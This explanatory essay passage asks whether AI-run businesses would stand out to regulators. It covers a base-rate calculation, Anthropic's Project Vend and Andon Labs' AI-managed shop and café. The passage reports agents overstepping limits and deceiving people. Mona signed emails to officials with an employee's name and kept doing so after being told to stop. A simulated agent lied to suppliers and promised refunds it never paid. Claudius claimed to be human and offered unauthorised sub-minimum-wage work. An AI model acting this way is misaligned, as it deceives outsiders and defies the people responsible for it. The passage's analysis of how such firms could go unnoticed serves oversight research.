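The studies also cover listed companies, which have to publish audited accounts. US law generally doesn't require private companies to have an audit, though a lender or investor may ask for one. Most one-person companies therefore have no auditor to compare their revenue with their headcount. A bank is more likely to examine them, and it usually starts with their payments.

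### A law that treated staff as a sign of a real business

Congress did once make the number of employees part of a test for companies that might hide their owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which it passed in January 2021, required most small companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. It exempted a company that had all of the following:

- more than 20 full-time employees in the United States
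- a physical office in the country
- more than $5 million in US sales or receipts on its previous year's tax return

Under the exemption, staff, an office and sales together counted as evidence that a company was a real business and not a shell. High revenue didn't make up for a small staff, so Medvi, with two employees and $401 million in sales, would not have qualified, while a factory with 25 full-time workers and $6 million in sales would have.

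Failing the test didn't mark a company as suspicious. FinCEN expected that about 32.6 million companies would have to report in the first year, and all of them had to provide the same kind of information, whether they had 20 employees or none. The reports named owners and people with substantial control over the company but didn't include the number of employees, so FinCEN could not have used them to identify companies without staff.

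The duty to report began in January 2024, but FinCEN's interim rule of March 21, 2025, exempted every company formed in the United States. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent with a final rule that keeps the same framework, according to Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* (2026). Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues report in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that the rule took effect on August 14.

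Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report their owners to FinCEN, and they don't have to name owners who are US persons, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The 20-employee test now matters only to these companies. FinCEN will also delete the information US persons have already submitted, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced. Banks still have to ask most corporate customers who owns them, so a US company without staff generally has to name its owners to its bank but not to FinCEN.

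## Would an AI-run firm stand out among these firms?

An AI-run firm probably would not stand out because of its payroll. Even if every AI-run firm had high receipts and no staff, an investigator who searched for those two features would mostly find firms that people run. An AI-run firm is more likely to attract attention through its mistakes, and the few businesses that AI systems have openly run so far have made many.

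### A base-rate calculation

The base rate is the share of a population that has the property one is looking for, before any test. Nobody knows what share of firms an AI runs, so the calculation below rests on three assumptions:

- 50,000 human-run US firms have no payroll and more than $1 million in yearly receipts.
- 100 AI-run firms exist.
- All 100 of them fit the same profile.

The first number is less than half of the Census Bureau's count of 117,060, and some of the companies in that count may lease their workers. The second is a guess. For a rough comparison, one visitor counted about 5,900 companies on Polsia, whose AI system builds and runs businesses for customers. If those companies did as well as nonemployer businesses in general, about 23 of them would take in more than $1 million, and people would still make the decisions at some of those 23.

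If an investigator opened a file on every firm that fits the profile, an AI would run 100 of the 50,100 firms, or about 0.2%. IRS field staff finished 4,265 examinations of S corporation returns in fiscal 2025. At that pace, they would need almost 12 years to examine all 50,100 firms.

If 100 of the 36.4 million US businesses were AI-run, they would make up one in 364,000. Looking only at large firms without payroll improves the odds of finding one by a factor of about 700, but the starting odds are so low that nearly all the remaining firms are still human-run.

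The investigator could then apply a second test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the result:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of AI-run firms that the test flags, divided by the share of human-run firms that it flags. Before the test, the odds that a firm is AI-run are 100 to 50,000, or 1 to 500, so the ratio has to be 500 for a flagged firm to have even odds of being AI-run.

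Few tests are that good. A test that flagged 90% of AI-run firms and 5% of human-run firms would have a likelihood ratio of 18. Among 100 AI-run firms and 50,000 human-run ones, it would flag 90 AI-run firms and 2,500 human-run ones, so about 3.5% of the flagged firms would be AI-run. For half of the flagged firms to be AI-run, the test could wrongly flag only 90 human-run firms, or 0.18% of them.

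Two independent tests, each with a ratio of 18, would have a combined ratio of 324, enough to raise the probability to about 39%. But signs of automation usually aren't independent. A firm whose software answers customers at three in the morning probably also reorders stock at that hour, whether a person or an AI makes its decisions, so the second observation adds little to the first.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

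| Assumption changed | AI-run share of the firms that fit | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 501 | 500 |
| 10 AI-run firms | 1 in 5,001 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 AI-run firms | 1 in 51 | 50 |
| 10,000 AI-run firms | 1 in 6 | 5 |
| 25,000 human-run firms | 1 in 251 | 250 |
| 117,060 human-run firms | 1 in 1,172 | 1,171 |
| Only half of the AI-run firms fit the profile | 1 in 1,001 | 1,000 |

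In the last row, the search also misses the other 50 AI-run firms. The number of AI-run firms matters most, because a guess of 100 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. The number of human-run firms is also uncertain, but the Census count limits it to a much narrower range.

### Project Vend

The best-known trial of an AI-run business began in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

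The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, better software and additional machines in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic and its partner, the startup Andon Labs, also added a second AI agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite its chief executive.

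Claudius chose products, researched prices and dealt with customers, but a human had to approve every purchase because it had no access to a payment system. People also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

Employees also stopped some unlawful plans. The two agents were ready to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Claudius offered someone $10 an hour to guard the shop, which was far below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support." The shop was not an AI-run firm by LoPucki's strict test, which allows no human part in the decisions.

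### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs gave its next agents more freedom. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave an AI agent called Luna a debit card, according to *When an AI agent opens a new store*. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

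Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* describes the founders as free to sit back and watch. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by Luna, reports that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and takes broken tools and strategic doubts to a human "Board". In one week, Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed the employees' schedules without asking anyone.

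Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the local news site SFGATE who thought that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store." He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended, but he still considers Luna a decent manager.

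Luna's first dismissal of an employee, in August 2026, could support either view. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. People at Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to look up its rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Both Luna and Andon Labs could truthfully claim to have made the decision, so even a well-informed investigator might struggle to classify the business.

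The shop had not made a profit by August. In September, Luna had about $60,000 of its $100,000 left, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. If the balance keeps falling by about $8,000 a month, the money will run out in spring 2027, roughly two years before the lease ends.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona manages. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how Mona read the lease, made a task list, advertised for staff and hired two baristas. Mona also negotiated with customers. One paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to put its name on a pastry for three months.

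Mona handled ordering badly. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, and placed ten orders with a single supplier in 48 hours. The baristas put its odder purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf where customers could see them.

The café took in about 44,000 kronor ($4,659) in its first two weeks. At that rate, it would take in about $121,000 a year. But business has since been slow, Tuutti (2026) reported in November in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On most days the café makes fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days Mona costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

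The shop and the café each have employees and take in far less than $1 million a year, so neither fits the profile in the base-rate calculation. A search for large businesses with no payroll would have missed them.

They may also be weak evidence of how an AI system would do in an easier business. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg 2026), Petersson says that the simpler the operation, the better the AI performs, and he doubts that humans could do much better than the AI with the vending machine. A software company doesn't have to order food, so an AI system might run one better than it runs a café. The software company would also need fewer staff.

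### How landlords, banks, suppliers and permit offices responded

None of these accounts mentions anyone refusing to do business because an AI was in charge. But most outsiders were dealing with a human-run company. Andon Labs signed the leases, so the landlords had a conventional tenant. The bank presumably also regarded Andon Labs or its founders as its customer, regardless of who carried the debit card.

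Mona handled more of the paperwork in Stockholm. It arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. The Swedish police, who handle outdoor seating permits, returned Mona's first application because it included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen, but they approved a later version. They would probably have returned the same sketch from a human applicant.

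Suppliers filled Mona's orders, and Mona then sent them emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it wanted to cancel or change an order. Mona also signed emails to the alcohol licensing office with an Andon Labs employee's name, because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did so again with a different employee's name. There is no report that the officials noticed.

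Sweden's labor authorities inspected the café, and it passed. They had something to inspect only because the café had employees, all of whom Andon Labs formally employs. This is almost the reverse of what the staffing argument implies, since the inspectors would have had no reason to visit a website with no staff.

All of these businesses were open about being experiments. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that a screen in the café explains the experiment to customers, and that Andon Labs itself has a staff of ten. The trials are good evidence that outsiders will deal with an AI system when a human-run company takes responsibility for it. They are much weaker evidence about an AI-run firm that hid what it was or had no owner.

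### The missing owner

Supporters of the staffing argument could reply that this difference is the one that matters. A freelance designer with no employees still takes money out of the business, answers letters and can explain her decisions to an official. Tax authorities may be comfortable with 30 million businesses without employees because nearly all of them have an owner who does these things. If so, their acceptance of those businesses is little evidence of how they would treat a firm with no owner.

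The reply is strong for some AI-run firms and weak for others. Many would have a human owner. Andon Labs owns its shop and café, and Polsia's customers own their businesses even if they never open the nightly email. An owner who leaves every decision to an AI system can still collect the profit, sign the tax return and meet an examiner, so the existing acceptance mostly does carry over to these firms.

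It carries over less well to a firm that no human owns, such as Bayern's company without members. No such firm is publicly known to be trading. If one existed, nobody would take profits out for personal use, so the money would build up or go back into the business. In the US, a corporation that keeps more profit than its business reasonably needs, so that its shareholders can avoid tax on dividends, can owe an extra 20% tax. But this rule depends on what the shareholders gain, so it is hard to apply to a firm that has no shareholders. Keeping profits is also common. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, for example, has not paid a dividend since 1967.

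Whether a firm answers letters is a poor test of whether an AI or a person runs it. An AI system that can apply for a permit can probably answer most questions about it, and human owners sometimes ignore their mail, as Medvi's did with its first lawsuit.

An AI-run firm could still stand out when an official questions it. An official can ask the owner of a human-run firm why it did something and get an answer from the person who decided. At an AI-run firm, a human representative could only report what the system had done or pass on its explanation.

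### When a complaint, an audit or a lawsuit arrives

A complaint rarely leads to anyone at the firm being questioned. If a customer never receives a refund, their bank can reverse the payment without speaking to anyone at the firm. A consumer agency can read the firm's website and order changes to it.

AI-run firms might generate more complaints than most firms. Daily Sabah reports that in an earlier Andon Labs vending-machine simulation, the AI agent promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, objects that the suppliers and police officers who dealt with Mona's errors never agreed to take part in an experiment. He thinks people should check any message an AI agent sends that affects outsiders. Someone who loses time to an agent's mistakes has a good reason to report the business, but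 the report would probably be about the mistakes.

An audit can go further, because an examiner may want to talk to somebody who knows the business. A hired accountant could explain the books, but if asked why the firm had paid one supplier twice the usual price, the accountant might have to reply that the software had chosen the supplier. Many highly automated firms would give the same reply, so to identify an AI-run firm the examiner would need to ask who had set the software's rules and who could change them. As with the S corporation owner who does no work, the examiner would have little reason to keep asking once the tax question was settled.

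Lawsuits place the most demands on a firm. In US federal courts, a company must appear through a lawyer, and its opponent can require it to choose someone to testify under oath on its behalf. The witness must testify to what the company knows or can reasonably find out. If the opponent asked who had decided to stop deliveries, an honest witness for an AI-run firm would have to say that an AI system had. But the opponent would ask only if the answer mattered to the case, and many cases settle before anyone testifies.

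Even sworn testimony might not achieve a likelihood ratio of 500, because some human owners would have a motive to blame their software for decisions they made themselves. They could do so to avoid responsibility or, in an S corporation, to justify paying themselves a lower wage. If only 0.2% of the 50,000 human owners did this when questioned, they would give 100 false answers, as many as there are AI-run firms in the example.

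The longer an AI-run firm operates, the more likely it is to be questioned at some point. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody will have to explain under oath who makes the firm's decisions. Over ten years, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With a yearly chance of 1% it is just under 10%, and with 20% it is almost 90%. Nobody has measured the yearly chance, and it surely varies by industry. For example, a seller of weight-loss drugs is much more likely to end up in court than a seller of desk lamps.

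A firm that nobody owned might fail to send a lawyer or a witness. A court could then rule against it by default, and the winner could seize money from its accounts, which might put it out of business. So the objection about the missing owner is partly right, because such a firm would be fragile when challenged, but it might close without anyone learning that an AI had run it.

### Does growth bring closer scrutiny?

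A larger AI-run firm would have fewer human-run firms to blend in with. Suppose 500 human-run firms and 10 AI-run firms have no payroll and more than $50 million in receipts. One in 51 would be AI-run, ten times the share in the original example, and an investigator could realistically examine all 510. These numbers are again assumptions, but receipts that high are much rarer than receipts of $1 million.

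Growth also brings a firm into contact with people who have their own money at stake. A lender considering a $5 million loan will probably want to meet whoever runs the business. Investors, insurers and large customers have similar reasons to ask, as did the marketing firm that made Medvi's owner guarantee the company's debts. Unlike a tax examiner, they could lose money if the firm is run badly, so they care who makes the decisions. They are the outsiders most likely to find out that an AI is in charge, but they might not mind, especially if the firm is profitable, and they would usually have no duty to tell the authorities.

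Some official checks are weaker for a firm that grows without hiring than for a conventional firm with the same sales. In the United Kingdom, having few employees counts toward an exemption from yearly audits. Several US employment laws apply only to employers above a certain size. The main exception among the industries considered here is trading, where EU rules require named people however small the firm is.

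### How the comparison is changing

Lawful one-person firms with high revenue are becoming more common. Stripe found that the number of one-person firms on its platform with more than $1 million in revenue doubled in two years. If the 50,000 human-run firms in the example doubled while the number of AI-run firms stayed at 100, the AI-run share would fall to one firm in 1,001.

But AI-run firms may multiply faster. NanoCorp, a startup backed by Y Combinator, offers customers an autonomous company from a single prompt, according to its entry in Y Combinator's directory. The company's AI agent is supposed to maximize revenue and avoid bankruptcy "with no human intervention." In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, the platform its own businesses run on, and opened a waitlist. Pion gives AI agents access to email, a phone, banking and a browser. Petersson told Fortune that the danger to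 established companies would come from competitors that "basically have no humans in them at all."

These are sales pitches from people who profit if the idea catches on, and creating a company is much easier than finding customers for it. Still, if the number of AI-run firms in the example rose from 100 to 1,000 while the number of human-run ones doubled, AI-run firms would make up one in 101. Having no payroll would then seem more ordinary, even though a larger share of the firms without payroll would be AI-run.

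Platforms that sell AI management might be a better source of information than payroll records, because they know who their customers are. Their customer lists would include some who make all their own decisions and would leave out firms that run their own AI systems. But the lists would show the use of AI, which payroll records don't.

### Proposals for new signals

Some proposals would identify AI agents when they deal with outsiders. The most relevant is the digital certificate that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want AI-run companies to attach to everything they do. If a firm complied, a supplier or permit office could see at once that an AI ran it. But a missing certificate wouldn't expose an AI-run firm that didn't comply, because the 50,000 human-run firms wouldn't have one either. No government has adopted this academic proposal.

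The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is working on a narrower problem. In February 2026 it asked for comments on a project about how organizations should identify AI agents and control what they can access. The project would help a company know which agent was using its systems, but it is not designed to tell outsiders who runs the company. The institute's standards are also generally voluntary.

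Other proposals ask employers how AI affects their staffing:

| Measure | What it asks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York State's layoff notice | Whether automation contributed to a mass layoff | In use since March 2025 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner | How many people large employers laid off, hired or decided not to replace because of AI | Introduced in Congress in November 2025, apparently not passed |

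In early 2026, about a year after New York added its question, the press reported that no employer had answered yes, though some had announced large layoffs while investing heavily in AI. The Senate bill would cover more employers and require regular reports, but it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could then reintroduce it.

Neither measure would help much in identifying an AI-run firm, because both depend on jobs that existed or that an employer had planned to fill. A firm that never had employees has no layoffs to report. These reports would mainly reveal conventional companies that are becoming highly automated.

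Identity checks on official websites are another possible signal. Many Swedish services already require BankID, an electronic identity tied to a particular person. The police service that Mona used to apply for outdoor seating didn't require it, according to Andon Labs, which Willison quotes. If it had, a human would have had to log in to submit the application. The police would then have had the name of someone to call about the sketch, though they still wouldn't have known whether that person had looked at it.
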